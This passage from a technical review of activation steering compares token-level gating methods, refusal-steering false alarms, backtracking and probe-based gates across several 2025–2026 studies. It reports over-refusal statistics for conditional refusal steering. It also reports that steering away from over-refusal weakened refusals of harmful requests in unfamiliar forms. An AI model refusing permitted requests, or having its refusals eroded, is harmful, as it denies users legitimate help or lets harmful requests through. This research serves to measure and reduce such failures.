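Halving the strength of full steering recovered about as much capability as steering only four tokens, but removed most of the steering effect. At 80% strength, full steering had a slightly weaker effect than the prompt-only vector and only a third of its accuracy on mathematics. These reduced-strength results are better evidence for limiting which positions are steered than the full-strength figures are. Steering four tokens still lowered the GSM8K score by 18 points, partly because responses that gave correct code instead of a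 number were marked wrong.

On the smaller models, prompt-only steering expressed the concept less strongly than steering every token. On GSM8K, where prompts have about 1,000 tokens, its concept score on Gemma 2 2B was 0.36, against 1.42 for steering every token. Its better accuracy there (50.3% against 5.6%) came partly from its much weaker steering effect. The four steered tokens probably have less influence in a long prompt because they receive a smaller share of the attention. On Qwen, the gap in concept score was much narrower, at 1.02 against 1.28.

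Bao and colleagues warn that an operator can't simply reuse a vector made for every token on the prompt alone. Their prompt-only directions had a cosine similarity below 0.25 with the directions trained for every token. Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got good results from ordinary difference-of-means vectors at a single token, perhaps partly because they measured those vectors at the position where they steered. The targets also differ. Refusal, politeness and answer formats are things a model does readily, while many AxBench concepts, such as string concatenation in code, have nothing to do with the user's request. An ordinary vector at one token may be enough to trigger an existing behaviour, but working unrelated content into an answer may require a trained vector.

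## Spending a fixed budget of steered tokens

Zhu and Zhu chose a separate layer and strength for each schedule, so their comparison of short prefixes with full steering doesn't show how much the choice of tokens matters by itself. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) isolate that choice in *Right Token, Right Time*. Within each model and task, all their methods add the same vector at the same layer and strength, through a token-level gate $m_t$ that is either 0 or 1.

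Each method is allowed to steer a fraction $p$ of the generated tokens, and the methods differ only in when they set $m_t$ to 1. With $p = 0.2$, a method steers about 20 tokens of a 100-token response.

One parameter of each gate is adjusted until the gate steers the budgeted share of tokens on held-out examples. Steering stays on during this adjustment because each push changes the scores of later tokens. If the threshold were set on unsteered text, the gate would open less often once the steering began to work. On the test prompts, every gate stayed within 0.04 of its budget. The budget is an average, so a gate that depends on the text can steer a larger share of tokens in some responses than in others.

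### A coin flip for every token

Stochastic Token Steering steers each token with probability $p$, regardless of what the token is or what came before it. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) introduced it as a method in its own right. A few months later, *Right Token, Right Time* used it as a control, since a gate that reads the model's state has to beat random selection to be worth using.

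That paper steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to continue toxic prompts less toxically and neutral prompts with fear or sadness, and used separate classifiers to score the text. On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token, and steering 70% kept over 75% of the effect on both emotions. The fluency measurements come from Gemma on the toxicity task, where perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered.

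A small budget worked better for reducing toxicity than for inducing fear. On Gemma, steering 11% of the tokens achieved nearly half the toxicity reduction of steering 87%, but only 5% of the increase in fear. One likely reason is that once a continuation is no longer toxic, more steering can't reduce its toxicity further, whereas neutral text needs continued steering to become fearful.

Eshraghi and colleagues chose the strength under full steering, just below the point where the text deteriorated, and used it for every value of $p$. In a separate test on fear, they searched for the best strength at each $p$ and found that it tended to rise as $p$ fell. They regard frequency and strength as two ways to produce the same shift.

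If so, the obvious alternative to random steering is weaker steering at every token. Under the quadratic law from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering a random half of the tokens at full strength does half the damage of full steering, while steering every token at half strength adds up to the same total steering and does only a quarter of the damage. The paper doesn't compare the two directly. Its results show that full steering intervened on more tokens than necessary, but they leave open whether skipping tokens at random is a good way to reduce the number.

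### One coin flip for the whole opening

Stochastic Block Steering, from the same paper, flips a single coin for each response. With probability $p$ it steers the first 32 or 64 tokens, and otherwise it steers nothing. It looks like a test of early steering, but at $p = 0.5$ half the responses get no push at all, and the average score mixes them with the steered ones. The window also limits how much of the budget the method can spend. In a 128-token response, a 64-token window at $p = 0.5$ uses only about a quarter of the tokens. (The paper's definition puts the window in the prompt, but the measured shares fit a window over the generated text.)

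These are the results on Gemma 2 2B, as changes in the classifiers' probabilities:

| Method | $p$ | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.3 | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random tokens | 0.5 | 49.2% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random tokens | 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 64 tokens | 0.5 | 26.1% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| First 64 tokens | 0.9 | 53.1% | 0.232 | 0.135 |
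| First 32 tokens | 0.5 | 13.4% | 0.105 | 0.050 |
| First 32 tokens | 0.9 | 27.4% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

At equal $p$, steering random tokens outperforms block steering in every comparison in the table. But the toxicity reduction from block steering depends almost entirely on how many responses it steers and hardly at all on window length. We can estimate the effect on a steered response by dividing by $p$, since unsteered responses contribute nothing on average. At $p = 0.9$, this gives 0.256 for the 32-token window and 0.258 for the 64-token window, about the same as steering 87% of tokens at random. For fear, the estimates are 0.078 and 0.150, so later tokens matter more than they do for toxicity.

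Steering the first 32 tokens of *every* response would use about 30% of the tokens. By these estimates, it would do better than random choice at a similar budget, reducing toxicity by 0.256 rather than 0.193 and increasing fear by 0.078 rather than 0.055. The difference in fear is within the reported spread. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that early tokens are a poor place to steer.

### Steering where the model is uncertain

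*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA), which intervenes where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. SIA changes the next-token probabilities rather than the activations, but the same rule for choosing tokens could also work for activation steering.

SIA measures uncertainty by entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y)$$

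Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the next token $y$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and $\log n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely. If $H_t$ is below a threshold, SIA samples as usual. If it is above, a second network called the value model scores the ten likeliest tokens, and SIA reweights them:

$$\pi'(y) \propto \pi(y) \, e^{V(y)}$$

The value $V(y)$ estimates how good the finished response will be if $y$ comes next. Suppose four tokens each have a probability of 25%, and one has a value 1 higher than the others. Reweighting raises its probability to 48%. But if the model gives one token a probability of 99%, reweighting raises a 1% alternative with the same advantage to only 2.7%. Reweighting has little effect where the model is confident, so skipping those tokens loses little.

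The rule can miss tokens where steering matters. The best threshold was close to 1.0 across models and tasks, but with natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69. A model that gives "Sure" and "Sorry" equal probability would therefore not trigger an intervention, and neither would one that is almost certain to comply with a harmful request. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens strongly affect later text.

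They trained the value model on about 117,000 responses that a reward model had scored. Earlier methods train the prediction after every token to equal the final score $R$. SIA asks only that the average prediction match it:

$$\text{loss} = \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_t - R \right)^2$$

This lets values differ from token to token, but the loss doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them. For a two-token response with a score of 2, the values 1 and 3 fit as well as 3 and 1. To test whether the differences track quality, Hu and colleagues inserted nonsense, filler and repetition into good responses. The value model gave the damaged stretch clearly lower values than the rest in 84% to 93% of cases, depending on the model and data.

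On Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, choosing tokens by entropy gave better results than random choice, an opening window, or a rule based on how far back the model's attention reaches, at nearly every share of tokens steered. Random choice did poorly. The opening window did about as well as entropy only on harmful requests, when the share of steered tokens was small. High-entropy tokens cluster near the start on those requests, so the two rules pick many of the same positions.

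Intervening at 20% to 80% of tokens usually gave the best results. On general instructions, the reward score of Qwen3 1.7B rose from 2.55 to 4.16 with guidance at every token and to 6.20 with SIA. Guidance at every token scored slightly higher than SIA on harmful requests (12.86 against 12.66), and on both sets with Llama 3.2 3B. SIA reduces computation more consistently than it improves quality. Scoring ten candidates at every token takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, while scoring them at a fifth of the tokens takes about twice as much. The value model also roughly doubles the memory needed.

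### Acting before or after the uncertain choice

Eshraghi and colleagues took only the selection rule from SIA. One of their baselines opens the gate when entropy is high, and another when entropy has risen since the previous token. When the gate opens, both apply the shared steering vector, without a value model or reweighting.

The baselines also differ from SIA in timing. The model's entropy for the next token is known only at the end of a forward pass, after the steered layer has run. The baselines therefore use the entropy from the previous step and steer just after the model has made its uncertain choice, while SIA changes the choice itself. Weak results from these baselines are evidence about a delayed entropy gate, but only weak evidence about SIA as a whole.

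Running the token again makes it possible to steer activations without the delay. *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems with a method called Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST). If the entropy after a token exceeds a threshold, HEST deletes that token's cached keys and values and reruns the token with its activation edited at one layer, before choosing the next token. The steering direction comes from a small probe trained to order activations by entropy, and each edit moves the activation towards states that the probe scores as confident. The probe places activations in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry suited to branching structures, so the direction varies from one activation to the next.

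HEST steered a median of 0.8% to 3.0% of the tokens in a solution. Across three models and two test sets, average accuracy rose by 0.08 to 1.07 points. In the largest test, 5,000 problems on Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 76.8%. Steering fixed 134 problems and broke 86, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

Zhang and colleagues also varied which tokens they steered while keeping the step in the probe's space the same. On 500 problems, steering the high-entropy tokens raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine problems. Steering every token lowered it by 0.2 points, and steering the starts of reasoning steps, which are about as numerous as the high-entropy tokens, lowered it by 0.4. This comparison used only one model and one probe. At the strength chosen on separate data, the same model gained only 0.5 points on average over three probes. Steering the chosen tokens in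 random directions barely changed accuracy, but the controls did not include steering randomly chosen tokens.

High-entropy tokens are an obvious place to apply a steering direction that leads from hesitation to confidence. Entropy may be a much worse guide for removing toxicity or adding fear, because a model can be unsure of a word for reasons unrelated to either.

### Steering the least aligned tokens

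Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) bases its choice on the target behaviour. Eshraghi and colleagues build the steering vector from the ten SAE features whose average activation differs most between texts with the behaviour and neutral texts. They add the features' decoder directions and scale the sum to length 1. The probe $u$ is the same vector, with its sign flipped when the aim is to suppress the behaviour, so a higher score always means closer to the goal. The gate opens on low scores:

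$$m_t = 1 \;\text{ if }\; u \cdot h_t \le \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets the budget of steered tokens. Running the gate takes one dot product per token and no pass through the SAE. The gate resembles the per-token trigger in *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal et al.), with $\tau$ calibrated to the budget.

Although the strength is the same, the comparison with random choice isn't quite clean, because every steered activation goes through two corrections that change the size of the push. One rescales the activation to its original length, and the other keeps its component along $v$ between 0 and 40. In Eshraghi and colleagues' earlier tests on Gemma, these corrections and a penalty on repeated words together cut perplexity from roughly 82 to 30.

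For toxicity on Gemma, $v$ points towards toxic text and the strength is −35. Ignoring the rescaling, a token with 20 units of the toxic direction is pushed to −15, then brought back to the lower limit of 0, for a net change of −20. A token with 2 units changes by only −2, and one with −5 units moves 5 units *towards* toxicity. The result is close to the directional ablation described earlier. For fear, the strength is 30, and the upper limit of 40 reduces the change for tokens that already have a lot of the fear direction. A token with 5 units moves by the full 30, while one with 25 units stops at 40 and moves by only 15.

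CFP selects the tokens that these limits allow to move furthest, so it may apply more steering in total than random choice with the same number of tokens. Some of its advantage may therefore come from moving tokens further. The difference in total steering depends on how often ordinary activations reach the limits.

### A controller with memory

CFP treats a brief dip in alignment and a long drift the same way. Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), the main method in *Right Token, Right Time*, adds a memory of recent tokens, using an idea from control engineering.

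A controller compares a measurement with a target and acts on the gap. A proportional controller acts only on the current gap, like a heater that runs harder the colder the room is. It tends to settle short of the target because it needs some remaining gap to keep acting. An integral term adds up past gaps, so its contribution keeps growing until the gap closes.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) had already used such a controller in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. There, the gap is the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples, and the sum runs over layers. The controller sets the steering vector at each layer and has no rule for skipping tokens. On Qwen2.5 3B, the proportional term alone left some of the gap. Adding the integral term removed the remaining gap but caused overshoot, which was reduced by adding a term that responds to the gap's rate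 of change.

CLABS runs its controller over tokens and uses it to set the probability of steering. It first standardises the alignment score with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from calibration examples, then measures how far the score falls short of a target $s^*$:

$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{u \cdot h_t - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad e_t = s^* - \hat{s}_t$$

A running average keeps track of recent shortfalls, with $\beta$ as the memory rate:

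$$\bar{e}_t = (1 - \beta) \, \bar{e}_{t-1} + \beta \, e_t$$

The steering probability depends on both, and a coin flip with that probability decides whether the token gets the push:

$$p_t = \text{clip}(p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar{e}_t; \; 0, 1), \qquad m_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p_t)$$

The clip keeps the probability between 0 and 1. The controller gains are $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$, and calibration adjusts $p_0$ to meet the budget.

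The experiments used $s^* = 0.75$, $\kappa_p = 1$, $\kappa_i = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Suppose that $p_0 = -0.2$ and that the current token scores 0.25, so the shortfall is 0.5. If recent tokens have also fallen short, with a running average of 0.3, the update is

$$\bar{e}_t = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.34$$

$$p_t = -0.2 + 1 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.34 = 0.368$$

If recent tokens have instead been ahead of the target, with an average of −0.3, the same token gets a probability of 0.272. Recent tokens change the chance of steering by about 10 percentage points here, while the current shortfall contributes 50 percentage points.

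### When the feedback is stable

Feedback can go wrong. If each push has a large effect on the next score, the controller may swing between too much steering and too little. Eshraghi and colleagues analyse this risk with a linear model of how alignment responds:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \phi \, \hat{s}_t + (1 - \phi) \, s_0 + g \, m_t + \text{noise}$$

The persistence $\phi$ is the share of the current score that carries over to the next token, $g$ is how much one push raises the next score, and $s_0$ is the level without steering. With $a = \phi - g\kappa_p$, the controller is stable if

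$$0 \le a < 1 \quad \text{and} \quad 0 \le g\kappa_i < \frac{(2 - \beta)(1 + a)}{\beta}$$

With a persistence of 0.6, a steering gain of 0.5, both controller gains at 0.4 and a memory rate of 0.2, $a = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, which lies in the permitted range. The product $g\kappa_i = 0.2$ is far below the limit of $1.8 \times 1.4 / 0.2 = 12.6$, so the condition holds. On average, a disturbance eventually shrinks by about 29% with each token.

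The average shortfall then settles at

$$e_{\text{ss}} = \frac{(1 - \phi)(s^* - s_0) - g \, p_0}{1 - \phi + g(\kappa_p + \kappa_i)}$$

The denominator is 0.8 with the integral term and 0.6 without it, so the integral term cuts the steady error by a quarter. It can't remove the error completely, because its memory is leaky. When the shortfall is constant, the running average equals it, so the integral term acts like extra proportional gain. With the gains from the experiments and the same $\phi$ and $g$, it would cut the error by only a tenth.

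The controller achieves the smaller error by steering more often. Let $s^* = 0.75$, $s_0 = 0$ and $p_0 = 0.1$. Adding the integral term reduces the shortfall from 0.42 to 0.31, but the share of tokens steered rises from 27% to 35%. In the experiments, calibration would lower $p_0$ to get back to the budget. In the linear model, average alignment settles at

$$s_0 + \frac{g \, p}{1 - \phi}$$

for *any* gate that steers a fraction $p$ of the tokens, including a coin flip. The model therefore can't explain why one gate would beat another at the same budget. Eshraghi and colleagues accept this, and attribute the advantage of their gates to pushes having different effects at different tokens, which the linear model leaves out.

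The proof also assumes that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. With $\kappa_p = 1$, a change of one standard deviation in alignment is enough to move it across that whole range. If the scores during steering are roughly normal with the calibration spread, the assumption fails at more than 60% of tokens, where the gate is fully on or off. Eshraghi and colleagues don't estimate $\phi$ or $g$ for either of the models they tested, so they haven't checked whether the condition holds there. The stability result also applies only to the internal score, which can settle even when the generated text goes wrong.

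### Results at equal budgets

The evidence for CFP and CLABS comes from experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the same three targets as the earlier work. At the smallest budgets, both gates shifted the behaviour two to three times as much as random choice or the entropy gates did. As the budget grew, the methods steered mostly the same tokens, so their results converged. On the two emotions, CLABS reached 89% to 92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half the tokens.

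To measure side effects, the researchers applied the toxicity-reducing vector while the models answered ordinary instructions. The table gives the results at $p = 0.5$. Each win rate is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to the unsteered model's answer. The first figure is from GPT-5 mini and the second is from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE gate steers tokens whose activations the SAE reconstructs accurately.

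| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Win rate, Gemma | Win rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 23.0 | 21.4 | – | – |
| Every token | 41.2 | 36.9 | 43.2 / 44.9 | 43.1 / 45.6 |
| Random | 30.2 | 27.8 | 50.1 / 52.3 | 50.6 / 52.6 |
| High entropy | 28.1 | 26.1 | 54.0 / 54.0 | 53.1 / 53.6 |
| Rise in entropy | 29.4 | 27.0 | 50.8 / 55.0 | 52.0 / 54.1 |
| SAE reconstruction | 27.0 | 25.0 | 53.4 / 54.7 | 53.5 / 54.2 |
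| CFP | 24.5 | 22.8 | 57.1 / 56.4 | 57.0 / 56.0 |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 22.3 | 56.2 / 55.6 | 56.3 / 55.4 |

On Gemma, full steering raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, random choice raised it to 30.2, and CLABS raised it only to 23.9. The win rates are closer together and harder to interpret. Both models are base models, not trained to follow instructions, so even a small change in style may sway a judge.

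The perplexity gap may partly reflect a difference in how many tokens each method steers. The reported steering rates cover the behavioural tests but not these instructions. A gate calibrated on continuations of toxic prompts would probably open less often on a question about how US states got their names, whereas the coin flip steers half the tokens in any text. Staying closed on harmless text is useful in practice, but it differs from choosing better tokens within the same budget.

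Fear steering on Gemma provides a check, because its gates were calibrated on neutral text, which is closer to ordinary instructions. Perplexity was again lower with CLABS (25.4) than with random choice (33.1), so a difference in the number of steered tokens is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But at $p = 0.5$, the judges preferred CLABS's answers to the unsteered ones only 44.6% and 46.2% of the time. Even when the steered tokens are well chosen, steering towards fear makes an answer more fearful, whether or not the question calls for it.

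Another experiment tested the parts of CLABS separately on reducing toxicity in Gemma, with half the tokens steered. A constant steering probability lowered toxicity by 0.12. Using only the running average lowered it by 0.15, using only the current shortfall by 0.21, and using both by 0.24, with a spread of 0.02 to 0.03 between runs. The current token thus accounts for most of the improvement over a constant probability, and the running average adds a little more. CFP also uses only the current token and has no gains or target to tune, and Eshraghi and colleagues recommend it as the simpler choice when the budget isn't tight. Unlike Prefix Steering, none of the budgeted gates in their comparison uses its whole budget on the opening tokens.

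## When the trigger misfires

Matching CLABS or CFP to a budget determines how many tokens a gate steers, but not whether they are the right ones. A gate can open on harmless requests, open too late, or open at the right time without improving the result. Its inputs can also differ from its training data or include activations that its own steering has changed.

### False alarms and base rates

The number of users a gate wrongly refuses depends on its error rates and on how many requests are harmful. In Lee and colleagues' test, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals by 64 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 1.4 points on harmless ones. But 450 of the 950 test prompts were harmful, a far larger share than one would expect on an ordinary service. The table applies the same two increases to 10,000 requests.

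| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct refusals added | Wrong refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 140 |
| 1% | 64 | 139 |
| 10% | 640 | 126 |
| 50% | 3,200 | 70 |

The gate adds as many wrong refusals as correct ones when about 2.1% of requests are harmful, and more wrong than correct below that share. The wrong refusals are also hard to estimate, because the 1.4-point increase comes from only seven extra refusals among 500 harmless prompts (12 instead of 5). At a 1% harmful share, the true number of extra wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 285.

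A wrong refusal may matter much less than a harmful answer. Let $p$ be the share of harmful requests, $T$ the share of them that open the gate, $F$ the share of harmless requests that open it, and $c$ the cost of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a correct trigger. The net benefit per request is

$$pT - c(1 - p)F$$

A looser threshold raises both $T$ and $F$, and it pays only if

$$\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F} > \frac{c(1 - p)}{p}$$

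With $c = 1$ and equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the right-hand side is 1, so any loosening that raises $T$ more than $F$ is worthwhile. If only 1% of requests are harmful, $T$ has to rise more than 99 times as much as $F$. If a false alarm also matters only a tenth as much ($c = 0.1$), $T$ still has to rise more than 9.9 times as much.

CAST's threshold search ignores this because it maximises F1 on balanced data. By the earlier estimate, Hermes 2 Pro's gate opened on 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones, which gives an F1 of 0.89 on an even mix but 0.49 when 1% of requests are harmful. A hypothetical stricter gate that opens on 60% and 0.2% would have an F1 of 0.75 on the even mix and 0.67 at 1%, so the search would reject it even though it does better when harmful requests are rare. Hermes 2 Pro's gate opens on low scores, so lowering the threshold makes it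 stricter. Lee and colleagues describe this control but didn't test other settings.

One remedy is to cap the false alarm rate. *REACT* (2026) sets CAST's threshold so that the gate opens on at most 5% of harmless development prompts. That cap would still allow 495 false alarms among 9,900 harmless requests, so the operator should choose the cap based on expected traffic. A low cap also takes a lot of data to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs to test about 3,000 harmless prompts and see no false alarms.

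A gate can also fail to open when it should. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues fitted CAST to toxic text, its best F1 was between 70% and 73% on their three models. A gate that always opens scores 67% on balanced data, so the condition vector barely separated toxic from non-toxic text. Changing the threshold can't fix that, so the operator needs a better detector.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

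False alarms are more common on some harmless requests than on others. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests per model that the model had answered. For each request, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours. Five neighbours kept the structure of the original request, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless context. The researchers then steered the models towards refusal and detected refusals with a classifier, which agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92.6% of a sample.

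The table compares CAST with AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, and a refusal vector applied to every prompt. AdaSteer scales its steering strength by a harmfulness signal. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsteered | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| | Every prompt | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| | CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
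| | AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| | AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Unsteered | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| | Every prompt | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| | CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| | AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |
| | AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |

With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, but it answered a smaller share of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a drop of 26.3 points. With AlphaSteer, Gemma's share of these prompts answered fell by only 4 points, but its MMLU score fell by 10. An operator therefore needs both tests to detect these side effects.

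These neighbours are deliberately difficult, so the 26-point increase doesn't apply to ordinary traffic. But if 2% of 9,900 harmless requests were this close to harmful ones, the same increase would still produce about 52 more wrong refusals.

The obvious remedy is to include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones among the harmless examples when building the condition vector and choosing the threshold, and to keep a separate set of them for testing. Prompts with similar structure and prompts with alarming words both matter, because CAST's losses came more from the first kind on Llama and more from the second on Gemma.

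### Detecting the problem too late

Some problems don't show in the prompt. A model can answer a question about a common myth truthfully or falsely, and a prompt-level gate is set before the model has written either answer. A token-level gate can use evidence that appears during generation, but by the time it fires, the model may already have stated the falsehood.

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, deal with this by deleting recent text and writing it again. Their method, Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB), uses the same kind of attention-head probes as inference-time intervention. Each probe gives a probability $q_i$ that the answer is truthful, and FASB averages the remaining probability over the $k$ best heads:

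$$d_j = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - q_i)$$

The method then works as follows:

1. Generate tokens without steering and compute $d_j$ after each one, starting at token $s$.
2. If $d_j$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$, delete the last $s$ tokens.
3. Set the strength to $r = \alpha d_j$.
4. Generate the rest of the answer with that strength at every token, without checking again.

For TruthfulQA, Cheng and colleagues used 24 heads and $s = 10$, so FASB deletes the last ten tokens when it triggers. Suppose that $\alpha = 60$ and the deviation score reaches 0.55 at token 17. FASB keeps the first seven tokens and regenerates from the eighth at strength $0.55 \times 60 = 33$. If it triggers at token 10, the earliest possible point, it deletes the whole answer so far.

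The table gives TruthfulQA's main score and its two multiple-choice scores for Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Version | Truthful × informative | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 66.5 | 33.4 | 51.1 |
| Inference-time intervention, every token | 76.1 | 38.3 | 57.2 |
| Decision from the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9 | 59.9 |
| Decision during the answer, no backtracking | 62.1 | 35.0 | 53.6 |
| FASB, back ten tokens | 80.6 | 48.7 | 66.6 |
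| The same with constant strength | 82.1 | 43.0 | 62.1 |
| Back to the start of the answer | 81.6 | 48.8 | 67.6 |
| Check the finished answer, then restart | 82.0 | 50.7 | 67.5 |

Backtracking raised FASB's main score from 62.1% to 80.6%. However, while FASB raised truthfulness from 66.8% to 93.9%, it lowered informativeness from 99.5% to 85.8%.

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the 62.1% that late steering is worse than none, but their threshold tests cast doubt on this. The open-ended scores are identical at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which suggests that the gate never opened at either. The results should then match those of the unsteered model. Truthfulness nearly does, at 65.0%, but informativeness is 84.4% instead of 99.5%, and the main score is 54.9%. Some other difference between the runs may have lowered the scores. If so, the 62.1% should be compared with the 54.9%, and late steering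 helped a little. Backtracking still did far better than steering without it.

The threshold tests also show how much timing matters. The main score was 80.6% at a threshold of 0.4 and 78.4% at 0.5, then dropped to 63.3% at 0.6. Cheng and colleagues suggest excessive intervention as the reason, but their counts point the other way:

| Threshold | Fired at tokens 0–10 | Tokens 10–20 | Tokens 20–50 | Total |
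|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 304 | 94 | 9 | 407 |
| 0.5 | 166 | 159 | 75 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 109 | 222 | 352 |

At 0.6 the gate opened less often and much later. If it opens at token 35, going back ten tokens leaves the first 25 in place, and the claim in a short answer usually appears within those 25.

FASB was hardly selective at its best threshold. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and Cheng and colleagues cross-validated over two runs. If the counts cover one half of the questions, the gate opened on nearly every answer at 0.4. Setting the threshold to 0, which steers every answer from the beginning, gave 78.2%. Deciding *whether* to steer therefore accounts for at most 2.4 points of FASB's 4.5-point lead over inference-time intervention. At least 2 points must come from something else, such as setting the strength from the first words of the answer.

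Going back ten tokens means generating ten extra tokens for each answer that triggers it, or 20% more for a 50-token answer. Checking the finished answer and starting again doubles the number of tokens generated for each rejected answer. An operator who streams text to the user also has to hold back the last ten tokens, since FASB may still delete them. With a full restart, the operator can't show any text until the check is over.

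### A good probe that makes a poor gate

A probe can predict the right event and still be useless as a gate. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested this on reasoning models, which often stop to doubt and check their work as they write out long solutions. VERS adds a fixed vector at paragraph breaks to discourage these checks. On Qwen3 1.7B, it shortened GSM8K solutions by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. But accuracy fell by 8.2 points on the hardest level of MATH-500, perhaps because the steering removed checks the model needed.

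A gate could in principle leave those checks alone. To find them, Vitenko stopped the model before and after each of 43,539 episodes of doubt and made it give its current answer. The answer changed from wrong to right in only 1.8% of episodes, was right both times in 41.4%, and was wrong both times in 55.6%. Vitenko then trained a linear probe to predict, at every paragraph break, whether a useful check was about to start.

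The probe did well by the usual measure, ranking a break that preceded a useful check above one that didn't 84% of the time. But useful checks followed only about 0.5% of breaks, which brings back the base-rate problem. The gate treated the 10% of breaks with the highest scores as positive and caught 36.6% of those that preceded a useful check. Out of 10,000 breaks, about 51 would precede a useful check. The gate would fire at 1,000 breaks, catching 19 of the 51 and misfiring 981 times.

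In this experiment, a positive reading turns steering *off* at that break and the next three. For comparison, Vitenko skipped blocks of four breaks at random, at a rate chosen to leave the same share of breaks unsteered. Both versions attempted each of 400 difficult MATH problems four times.

| | Gate with probe | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks left unsteered (tuning set) | 27.8% | 28.2% |
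| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks per solution | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Redundant checks per solution | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The gate saved fewer tokens than random skipping and didn't improve accuracy. The one-point difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the difference in tokens is not. The gate kept twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but also 2.6 times as many redundant ones. It often fired at the start of a run of doubt, and with steering off, the whole run could continue.

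Vitenko also tried to make the vector selective by building it only from redundant checks. The new vector was almost identical to one built from useful checks, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, and it reduced accuracy about as much as the original. Neither result rules out selective steering, because the labels are based on whether the forced answer changed immediately after a check, and a check that doesn't change the answer immediately may still prevent a later mistake.

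A better target for the probe would be the effect of the intervention. An operator could continue the same solution from a given break with and without steering, compare the final answers, and train the probe to predict the difference. This requires generating many more solutions, but the gate would then base its decision on whether steering is likely to help.

### Inputs unlike the training data

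Steering can pass every test on familiar inputs and still fail on others. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) separates three things that steering should preserve: fluency and unrelated abilities (general specificity), behaviour closely related to the target (control specificity), and that related behaviour when the inputs change (robust specificity). Most earlier papers tested only general specificity, or none of the three.

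In the main experiment, the researchers steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They built the steering direction in five ways, each designed to preserve refusals of truly harmful requests. Most of the methods did this by including harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples. The researchers then scored safety from 0 to 1 on ordinary harmful requests and on harmful requests in an unfamiliar form. The table shows the range of changes in safety across the five methods.

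| Model | Ordinary form: unsteered | Ordinary form: change | Unfamiliar form: unsteered | Unfamiliar form: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety mostly held up on ordinary harmful requests, and MMLU, mathematics and fluency showed no significant loss, with one exception. On the unfamiliar form, safety fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where steering models to rely on the text supplied with a question left their answers accurate when there was no text but made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

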